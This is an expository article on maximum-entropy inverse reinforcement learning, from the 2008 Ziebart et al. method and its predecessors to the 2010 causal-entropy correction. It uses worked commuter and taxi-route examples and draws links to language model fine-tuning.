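# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from robotics to language models

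## Inferring a reward from behaviour before 2008

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function scores situations or actions, and IRL assumes that the observed agent seeks a high total score. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and looking for behaviour that scores highly. The main difficulty in IRL is that a great many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) responded to problems in earlier work by proposing a version that assumes nothing beyond what the data require. It became a standard method in route prediction and robotics, and its equations have since reappeared in the training of language models.

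### A drive to work as a decision problem

Researchers in this field usually describe an agent with a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes one choice after another. For a driver on the way to work, the state is the current stretch of road, and the action is the turn at the next junction. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. They are trivial for a car on a road network, since a left turn leads to the road on the left, but not for a robot whose wheels may slip.

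A policy is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average. Many papers multiply rewards by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less. A trajectory is one complete drive, with all its states and actions in order. Researchers conventionally call the observed agent the expert and the observing program the learner (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that the learner can study.

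Most early work assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of a state such as the type of road. Suppose our driver has three routes and cares only about miles of motorway and miles of street. Over ten working days the record looks like this:

| Route | Motorway miles | Street miles | Days taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 0 |
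| Back streets | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If the driver loses 1 point per motorway mile and 3 per street mile, the motorway route has a reward of −18 and the back streets −24. The learner has the table but not these penalties.

Two quantities from information theory will come up repeatedly. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A driver who always takes the same route has an entropy of 0, one who splits 60/40 between two routes has 0.97 bits, and one who picks evenly among three has 1.58 bits, the most that three routes allow. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

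$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

If a driver splits 50/50 between two routes and a model predicts 90/10, the divergence of the driver from the model is 0.74 bits, while the divergence of the model from the driver is 0.53 bits. The divergence of the driver from the model is infinite if the driver ever does something to which the model gave zero probability.

The same terms apply to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token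 to the text. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of general text, developers train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example answers and raise the probability of the tokens in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward function is learned from human preferences, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, a fixed earlier version of the same language model.

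### Copying the driver or inferring the goal

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded moment as a labelled example, with the state as the question and the expert's action as the answer, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Behaviour cloning needs no reward and no model of what actions lead to. Sun and van der Schaar point out that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens.

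Our driver never misses the motorway exit, so the recordings contain no example of what to do after missing it. A copy that does miss it ends up on unfamiliar roads, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as covariate shift, meaning that the states the learner meets in use differ from those in its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that it leads to compounding errors and to a bound on regret (the performance lost relative to the expert) that grows with the square of the task's length.

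An example makes it plausible that the bound grows with the square of the trip's length. Suppose the copy errs at 1% of junctions on familiar roads and the trip has 50 junctions. If errors had no after-effects, we would expect half an error per trip. But an error at junction 10 can spoil all 40 that follow, so the worst case scales with 50 × 50 × 0.01, which is 25. A known repair is to let the learner drive while the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. This brings the bound back to linear growth, but requires the expert to remain available.

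How much this should count against copying is less clear than it was in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss above, where the classical analysis counted mistakes. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, it proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

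where the left side is the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task does not appear on the right at all. Language models train on this same loss, so the quadratic bound is a weaker argument against SFT than it might seem.

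Despite this result, there is a separate reason to infer the goal. Arora and Doshi stress that rewards transfer better than policies. If the city closes the motorway, a cloned policy will still turn towards it, while a learner that has inferred the reward the driver assigns to a mile on each kind of road can plan a new route at once.

### Why a reward of zero explains everything

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to an introduction on LessWrong, partly because nobody can directly observe the reward functions of people and animals. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalised it. The learner is given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, which it assumes is optimal. It must find every reward function under which that policy is optimal.

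The answer is a set of linear inequalities. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the derivation from the definition of an optimal policy. Label the expert's action in each state $a_1$, and let the reward $R$ depend only on the state. The policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action $a$ leads to. In matrix form this is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$, where $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ and $V$ holds the value of each state. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which we can solve for $V$ and substitute:

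$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

Everything to the left of $R$ is known. Now set $R$ to zero in every state. Each inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$, which holds whatever the expert did. On the commute, if miles of both kinds cost nothing, all three routes score zero and tie for best, so no choice of route could ever count as evidence against that reward. The same goes for any reward that is equal in all states. And once some informative reward fits, so does every positive multiple of it. (A later literature worked out how far the ambiguity extends.)

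Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they looked for the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They also penalised large rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. The result is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Ng and Russell also gave a variant for the more realistic case in which the learner has only sampled trajectories.

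Ng and Russell offered these tie-breakers as heuristics. They are sensible, but nothing in the demonstrations supports them. A driver may only slightly prefer one road to another, and a procedure that maximizes the separation will still assign that driver a strong preference.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a person who drives well still cannot write down exactly how much weight to give following distance, lane and speed. They designed a method to learn a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if the learner never identifies that reward.

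The argument rests on linearity. Let $\phi(s)$ be the vector of features in state $s$ and suppose that the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$ for some unknown weights $w$. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Because the weights are constants, they come out of the sum, and the value of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward on average under every $w$, including the expert's own. Our driver averages 7.2 motorway miles and 4.4 street miles a day. If each motorway mile loses 1 point and each street mile loses 3, the driver loses an average of 20.4 points a day, and any other policy with the same two averages loses the same amount.

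An approximate match is enough for approximate performance. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's $\mu_E$, then

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \epsilon .$$

The inequality holds in both directions, so the learner cannot do much worse than the expert, but it also cannot do much better, which matters if the expert is mediocre. If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

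To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary one and repeat two steps. First, they find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Then they run reinforcement learning with the reward those weights define and add the resulting policy to the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights separate the expert from the collection by more than $\epsilon$. They prove that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations required depend on the number of features, not the number of states.

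Often no single policy in the collection matches the expert, so the learner has to mix several. Before each trip, it picks one at random with fixed probabilities and follows it for the whole trip. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities.

They tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks, a few of which carried reward. 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than a program needed if it just repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one. The conditions were favourable because the expert was optimal, the true reward was linear in the features, and the learner had an exact solver and a full model of the grid.

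A second experiment used a highway simulator. Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from avoiding collisions to hitting as many cars as possible, and each learned policy showed the same style as the demonstration. The demonstrator who avoided collisions spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and so did the learned policy. The match was less close for the aggressive style, where the policy spent 32% of the time in the middle lane and the demonstrator spent 47%. Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds, and the comparison was qualitative because there was no true reward to score the policies against. The learned weights mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions for the careful driver and a positive one for the aggressive driver, but Abbeel and Ng warned that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

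### Demanding a margin

Mobile robots gave researchers a reason to want the weights themselves. A typical robot of the time had a perception system that described the terrain and a planner that found the cheapest path across it, and engineers tuned by hand the costs that linked the two. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned those costs from example paths. They required each demonstrated path to beat every alternative by a margin, with a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from it:

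$$w\cdot f(y_i) + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_{y}\big[\,w\cdot f(y) + L(y, y_i)\,\big].$$

Here $f(y)$ counts the features along path $y$, $y_i$ is the demonstrated path, and the loss $L$ might count the places that $y$ visits and the teacher did not. The slack $\zeta_i$ allows a violation but adds a penalty. The method favours small weights among those that do well on this test.

In each round of training, the planner finds the best path under the current weights, with a bonus for places the teacher avoided. The algorithm then compares the features of that path with those of the teacher's path and shifts the weights to favour the teacher's. The method works with any fast planner, so it scales to large maps. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues gave it two sets of example paths over the same terrain, one that kept to the road and one that kept out of sight. From each set, the method produced a cost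 map and a route of the same kind for a part of the map not used in training.

The margin also rules out the zero reward, at least when the demonstrations are clean. With all weights at zero, no path scores higher than any other, so every constraint fails unless the learner adds slack, which the objective penalizes.

People are rarely that consistent. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They argued that this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something the demonstrator knew about. In our driver's case, the motorway and the back streets are both optimal only if a street mile carries exactly twice the penalty of a motorway mile. But then the mixed route has the same total penalty, so the demonstrated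 routes are no better than it.

Slack does not solve this problem. Suppose the loss is 1 for any route other than the one the driver took that day. Weights that favour the motorway over the back streets by a small amount $d$ reduce the slack by only $d/2$ on each of the six motorway days, because the mixed route sits halfway between the two. They add $d$ on each of the four back-street days, so total slack rises by $d$. Favouring the back streets raises it more, so the best solution is a reward of zero everywhere. If the loss is smaller for the mixed route, because it shares some road with both of the others, the weights favour the motorway and the planner takes it every day. Neither result describes a driver who takes the back streets four days in ten.

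Feature matching works better for this driver, since a mixture of policies can reproduce the averages, but too many different mixtures can do so. A learner that takes the motorway on two days in ten and the mixed route on the other eight also averages 7.2 motorway miles and 4.4 street miles. It therefore earns the same reward as the driver under any weights, yet it spends most days on a route the driver never used. The KL divergence of the driver from this learner is infinite, because the learner never takes the back streets and the driver sometimes does. A continuous range of other mixtures, between this one and the driver's own 60/40 split, has the same averages.

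Any policy that matches the driver's feature counts is enough to build a car that scores as well as the driver. Predicting the driver's route tomorrow requires choosing among these policies, and Ziebart and colleagues noted that Abbeel and Ng had proposed no way to do so. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over routes with the highest entropy among those that match the feature counts.

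## The maximum-entropy formulation of 2008

The preference for high entropy comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that when several distributions agree with everything we know, we should use the most spread-out one, since any other adds a preference that the evidence does not support. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion to the main paper, gives an extreme example of a low-entropy match, in which a model reproduces a driver's monthly interstate miles by avoiding interstates on every trip but one and driving in circles on that one. Maximizing entropy spreads the miles over many trips.

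*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another justification, from game theory. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities, and an adversary then picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Forecasting the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the average loss in the worst case.

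### From feature matching to an exponential

Write $\zeta$ for a path, $f_\zeta$ for its feature counts (such as miles of each kind of road) and $\tilde f$ for the average feature counts in the demonstrations. On a road network, where a given turn always leads to the same road, the problem is

$$\max_P \; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1 .$$

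No reward function appears here. One emerges from the solution, by the standard technique of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a price to each constraint and adds the priced constraints to the objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) writes out the result, with a vector $\theta$ of prices for the features and a single price $\eta$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1:

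$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \eta\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in the probability of any one path leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \eta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta) = e^{\eta-1}\, e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}.$$

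The first factor is the same for every path, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so we can replace it with a normalizing constant:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}} .$$

$Z$ is the partition function. Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the maximum.

The exponent $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is a weighted sum of features, the form that Abbeel and Ng had assumed for the reward, so we can read the multipliers as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each additional point of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.72. Even a bad path keeps some probability, so the model can accommodate a demonstrator who occasionally takes a poor route, which maximum margin planning had trouble doing.

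$Z$ must be finite, but Ziebart and colleagues point out that it may not be if paths can go on forever. Suppose that every junction offers three turns and every road segment has a reward of $-1$. The $3^n$ paths of $n$ segments each have weight $e^{-n}$, so together they contribute $(3/e)^n$ to $Z$. This contribution grows by about 10% with every added segment, so the sum diverges even though all the rewards are negative. Limiting the length of paths avoids the problem.

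### Seven drivers and three routes

In a small example with an exact solution, three routes to the same destination differ only in their length of local road, which is 0, 1 or 2 miles. Of seven drivers, four take the first route, two take the second and one takes the third. Together they drive 4 miles on local roads, an average of 4/7 of a mile per driver.

With a weight of $\theta$ per local mile, the three routes have exponentiated rewards of $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$. Matching the average requires

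$$\frac{e^\theta + 2e^{2\theta}}{1 + e^\theta + e^{2\theta}} = \frac{4}{7}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $e^\theta$ whose positive solution is 1/2, so $\theta = -\ln 2$, or about −0.69 per mile. The exponentiated rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and their sum $Z$ is 7/4, so the routes have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, halving with each extra mile of local road.

The model reproduces the drivers' split exactly, but only because I picked a convenient split. Seven drivers can cover 4 local miles in two other ways:

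| Drivers on the 0-, 1- and 2-mile routes | Average local miles | Entropy of the split | Ways to assign seven drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4/7 | 1.38 bits | 105 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 4/7 | 0.99 bits | 35 |
| 5, 0, 2 | 4/7 | 0.86 bits | 21 |

All three splits give the same $\theta$ and the same predictions, because the method uses only the average from the data. If the drivers split 5, 0, 2, the model still assigns a probability of 2/7 to the middle route, which nobody used. This mismatch doesn't show in the likelihood either, because the product of the model's probabilities for the seven drivers is $1024/7^7$ for all three splits.

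In exchange, the forecaster is protected against the worst case. The fitted model's average loss is 1.38 bits per driver whichever split is true. Someone who predicts a split of 5, 0, 2 does better if that is correct, but has an infinite loss if even one driver takes the middle route.

The result is similar for the commuter who took the motorway on six days, the back streets on four and the mixed route on none. The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities of 44% to the motorway, 32% to the mixed route and 24% to the back streets. It therefore predicts the mixed route on about one day in three, which is clearly wrong for this driver. Still, the KL divergence of the driver from the model is only 0.57 bits, whereas it was infinite for the mixture that matched the same averages without using the back streets.

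To do better, the learner needs more features. With a feature that marks the middle route, for instance, it could distinguish the 5, 0, 2 split from the 4, 2, 1 split.

### Fitting the weights

With many features there is no formula for $\theta$, so a program has to search for it. Ziebart and colleagues did this by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a demonstration is

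$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta),$$

and its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\, f_\zeta .$$

The second term comes from differentiating $\log Z$, which gives the expected feature counts under the model. So the gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the model's expected number of local miles is higher than the demonstrated number, the weight on local miles falls. The gradient is zero exactly when the expected and demonstrated counts match, which was the constraint in the entropy problem, so both problems have the same solution.

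Suppose we start the example from $\theta = 0$. The model gives all three routes equal probability and averages 1 local mile, so the gradient is 4/7 − 1, or −3/7. If we add the gradient to $\theta$ at each step, $\theta$ moves to −0.43, then −0.58, then −0.64, and approaches −0.69.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this equivalence as a general property of distributions of this exponential form, and cite a 1996 treatment of it in natural language processing. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes the converse, that any distribution of this form has the highest entropy among those with the same feature averages. The normal distribution, for example, has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance.

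Maximizing $L$ is also easy in principle. The second derivative of $L$ is minus the covariance of the features under the model, so it is never positive. Minimizing $-L$ is therefore a convex problem, and a program cannot get stuck at a local peak below the maximum. This holds when the reward is linear in the weights, a condition that *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly, and when the outcome of each action is certain. For uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper used an approximation with a flaw that Ziebart and colleagues corrected in 2010.

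A reward of zero no longer fits every set of observed choices. In the example, it predicts that drivers use all three routes equally, which does not match the data. The scale of the reward now matters too. Doubling $\theta$ would change the predicted shares from 4:2:1 to 16:4:1, so the size of the weight measures how consistently the drivers avoid local road.

A finite solution does not always exist, though. If all seven drivers took the route with no local road, the demonstrated average would be 0. The model's average is always above 0, so the gradient would push $\theta$ down forever. A feature that marks a route nobody used causes the same problem, so adding features can leave the model without a finite solution.

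The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large weights. Ziebart and colleagues argue for it on statistical grounds, since the demonstrated averages are estimates from a finite sample and should be matched only within some margin of error. They cite a proof by Dudík and Schapire that this relaxed problem is equivalent to maximizing the same likelihood with a penalty on the absolute value of each weight. They also state that the error bounds on the feature averages grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas margin methods rely on techniques that scale linearly.

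The guarantee of Abbeel and Ng carries over, because the fitted model matches the demonstrated features.

### Summing over paths without listing them

The gradient requires the model's expected feature counts, an average over all paths. A trip with 20 junctions and three possible turns at each has about 3.5 billion paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backward from the destination and then forward from the start.

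The backward pass computes, for each state $s$, the sum $Z_s$ of exponentiated rewards over all paths from $s$ to the destination. At the destination itself the sum is 1. Everywhere else it follows from the sums one step ahead:

$$Z_s = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\, Z_{s'},$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $s'$ is the state to which it leads. The probability of an action is its share of the sum:

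$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}\, Z_{s'}}{Z_s}.$$

The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the origin and distributes it through the network in these proportions, which gives the expected number of visits to each road. Multiplying each road's features by its expected visits and summing over all roads gives the expected feature counts.

The three routes form a small network. From home, the driver either takes the motorway straight to work, which has no local miles, or takes an exit to a junction. From the junction, one road to work has 1 local mile and the other has 2. With $\theta = -\ln 2$, the passes go as follows.

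1. Work has a sum of 1.
2. The junction has a sum of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.
3. Home has a sum of 1 + 3/4 = 7/4, which is the partition function from before.
4. At home, the driver takes the motorway with probability 1 ÷ 7/4 = 4/7 and the exit with probability 3/7.
5. At the junction, the shorter road has probability 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 and the longer one 1/3.
6. Going forward, the shorter road gets 3/7 × 2/3 = 2/7 of all trips and the longer one gets 1/7.

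The expected number of local miles is 2/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 2 = 4/7, as it should be. Each pass processes every road once per round, so the computation grows with the size of the map and the length of the trip, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

The two 2008 papers start the backward pass differently. The pseudo-code in the main paper gives every state a value of 1, which counts paths that end in any state. The companion paper gives the destination a value of 1 and all other states 0, as in the example.

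Programs usually store the logarithm of $Z_s$, because the exponentials quickly become too large for a computer to represent. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) recommend this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers call this logarithm the soft value function. In ordinary planning, the value of a state is the reward of the best path from it, which is −0.69 at our junction. The soft value there is −0.29, which is higher because the sum also includes the second road.

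Economists had already developed very similar mathematics. Rawat and Rust compare the method with dynamic discrete choice models, which Rust helped to pioneer in the 1980s. In these models, people maximize their reward, but the researcher cannot observe everything they care about. Under a common assumption about the unobserved part, the choice probabilities have the same form as in the maximum-entropy method.

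### Label bias

There was another way to get probabilities out of a reward function, and in 2007 two groups had used it (Ramachandran and Amir, and Neu and Szepesvári). It looks at one decision at a time. For each available action, find the reward $Q^*(s,a)$ of the best path that starts with it, and set

$$P(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)} .$$

The action-based model uses $Q^*$, which counts only the best continuation, whereas the maximum-entropy model uses $Z$, which adds up all of them. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the consequence with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. Our road network has this shape if we set all rewards to zero. At home, the best path by motorway and the best path by the exit are equally good, so the action-based model gives each 50%. At the junction, it splits the exit's 50% in half, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25%, although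 the driver has no reason to prefer any of them. In the maximum-entropy model, $Z$ is 2 at the junction and 3 at home, so each route gets a third.

The action-based model's probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If the three roads leave work separately, the model gives each a probability of one third on the way home, so the same roads with the same rewards have different probabilities in the morning and the evening.

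This is called label bias, a term from research on labelling the words in a sentence. The action-based model divides probability between paths only at the junction where they separate, so paths through parts of the map with many branches get too little. The best route may not be the most probable. Suppose the two roads after the exit have rewards of 0 and −0.1, and the motorway has −0.2. The action-based model gives the two roads probabilities of 29% and 26% and the motorway 45%, so it predicts the worst route most often. The maximum-entropy model gives the three routes 37%, 33% and 30%, in the same order.

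A second disadvantage of the action-based model is that fitting it by maximum likelihood is not a convex problem, so a program can end up at a local maximum, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a later review of their own work.

However, I don't think equal thirds is always the better answer. Suppose the two roads after the exit differ only in which side of a small park they pass. A driver who is indifferent between the motorway and the exit would probably take the motorway half the time and each road a quarter of the time. It would be strange if building the second road had raised the exit's share of traffic from a half to two thirds. Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. The maximum-entropy model treats every path as a separate option, however similar two paths are, and whether that predicts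 real drivers better is an empirical question.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Drivers do not all optimize the same simple quantity. The companion paper cites an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. To learn what drivers prefer, Ziebart and colleagues put GPS loggers in the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience and covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours.

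The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and over 900,000 transitions between them. GPS readings are noisy, so the researchers simulated many vehicles on the network and kept those that best matched the readings. They split the resulting routes into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stood still long enough, and dropped roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on 20% of the remaining trips and tested on the other 80%, or 7,403 trips.

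The 22 features counted miles by type of road, speed category and number of lanes, and turns by type (straight, left, right, hard left and hard right). A single set of weights covered all the drivers and destinations. To save time in this experiment, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of every possible path. This also limited driving in circles.

Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end. "Distance matched" below is the average share of the route that the model predicted correctly, and "90% match" is the share of trips for which it predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly.

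| Model | Distance matched | 90% match | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The two action-based rows come from the same trained model. One uses the model's most probable path, and the other uses the model's learned weights in an ordinary route planner.

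Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level, but they are not large. Maximum entropy matched 1.05 percentage points more of the distance than the better action-based variant, 3.5 points more than maximum margin planning and 6.4 points more than a planner that had learned nothing from the drivers. On the stricter 90% criterion, its lead over the better action-based variant was 2.2 points, or about 165 of the 7,403 trips. Rawat and Rust write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the average share of distance matched. The model got about 53% of trips right by the 90% criterion.

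The difference in log-probability looks more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical path a probability of about 1 in 940, and the action-based model about 1 in 2,700. I would be careful with this comparison for two reasons. First, the text describes the measure as an average over training paths, while the table caption refers to withheld paths. Second, a model that spreads its probability over a smaller set of good paths will give each of them more, so part of the gap could come from the training shortcut if the action-based model did not use it.

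Better features may have helped more than the change of method. In the companion study, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment, with a penalty to keep the weights small. The model then matched 82.6% of distance and reached the 90% criterion on 61.0% of trips. They trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20% this time, so some of the gain may come from more training data. The travel-time planner scored almost the same as before, at 72.5% and 44.0%, which suggests that the test trips were about equally difficult.

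A probability for every path also allows predictions that a route planner cannot make. The probability of a particular next turn is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that begin with it. On 55,725 decisions at intersections, the companion model was right 93.2% of the time with the contextual features and 91.0% without them. The best model that used only the frequencies of past turns was right 86.2% of the time.

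The method can also infer where a driver is going. If a cab has driven from $A$ to $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{destination}\mid \text{path so far}) \propto \frac{Z_{B\to \text{destination}}}{Z_{A\to \text{destination}}}\; P(\text{destination}),$$

where each $Z$ is a sum over paths between the two places. The fraction is small for destinations from which the cab has been driving away. After 10% of a trip, the average error was 6.7 km, against 7.7 km for the best version of an existing system called Predestination. By the middle of the trip, the two were about equal.

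Snoswell and colleagues later tested the 2008 pseudo-code on data from 442 taxis in Porto, with about 293,000 road segments and 19,359 usable trips. They compared it with their own algorithm, which fits the same model but computes the expected feature counts exactly. Their algorithm predicted routes better than a planner that always takes the shortest path. The 2008 pseudo-code matched roughly a tenth of the distance that the shortest-path planner did, in the same range as random weights. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published procedure is approximate. Since the exact algorithm did well on the same trips, the failure in Porto is evidence against the pseudo-code, not the maximum-entropy model.

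## The 2010 correction for chance events

The path distribution of 2008 suits a road network, but a robot whose wheels may slip controls only part of what happens next. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues began in 2008 with an exact formula. Suppose someone draws in advance the result that every action would have in every state. Given one such draw, the world is deterministic and the usual distribution applies, so averaging over all possible draws gives the answer. There are far too many draws to average over, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that every draw has the same partition function. That leaves

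$$P(\zeta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ is the probability of the next state. The formula multiplies the exponentiated reward of each path by the probability of the chance events along it.

### Counting on luck

A sure reward of 1 and a fair gamble that pays 0 or 2 both have an expected reward of 1, but the approximation weights an action by its expected exponentiated reward. The sure option has a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$, and the gamble has a weight of $(e^0 + e^2)/2 = 4.19$. The gamble therefore gets 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72), or about 61% of the probability.

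The bias grows with the stakes, because the exponential function magnifies the good outcome far more than it shrinks the bad one. Given a choice between a certain reward of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20, the approximation assigns a 99.99% probability to choosing the gamble.

Listing the three possible paths shows what has gone wrong:

| Path | Weight | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the sure reward | 2.72 | 39.3% |
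| Gamble and win 2 | 3.69 | 53.4% |
| Gamble and win nothing | 0.50 | 7.2% |

The formula puts the chance of a win at 53.4%, which no behaviour could produce, because even someone who always gambles wins only 50% of the time. It also implies that 88% of gambles succeed, even though the coin is fair. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) describes the general problem that a distribution that maximizes entropy over whole paths need not be the product of a policy and the real transition probabilities.

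Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explained that the formula wrongly treats the agent as if it could choose the outcome of a chance event by giving up some reward. Moving the transition probability $T$ into the exponent adds $\log T$ to the reward. For the gamble, this is a penalty of 0.69, so winning scores $2 + \log\frac12 = 1.31$, which is still more than the sure 1.

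Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A safe path reaches a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the approximation still gives the shortcut a third of the probability, although its average reward is −49.5. If the agent discounts the extra step on the safe path heavily enough, the approximation makes the shortcut more likely than the safe path.

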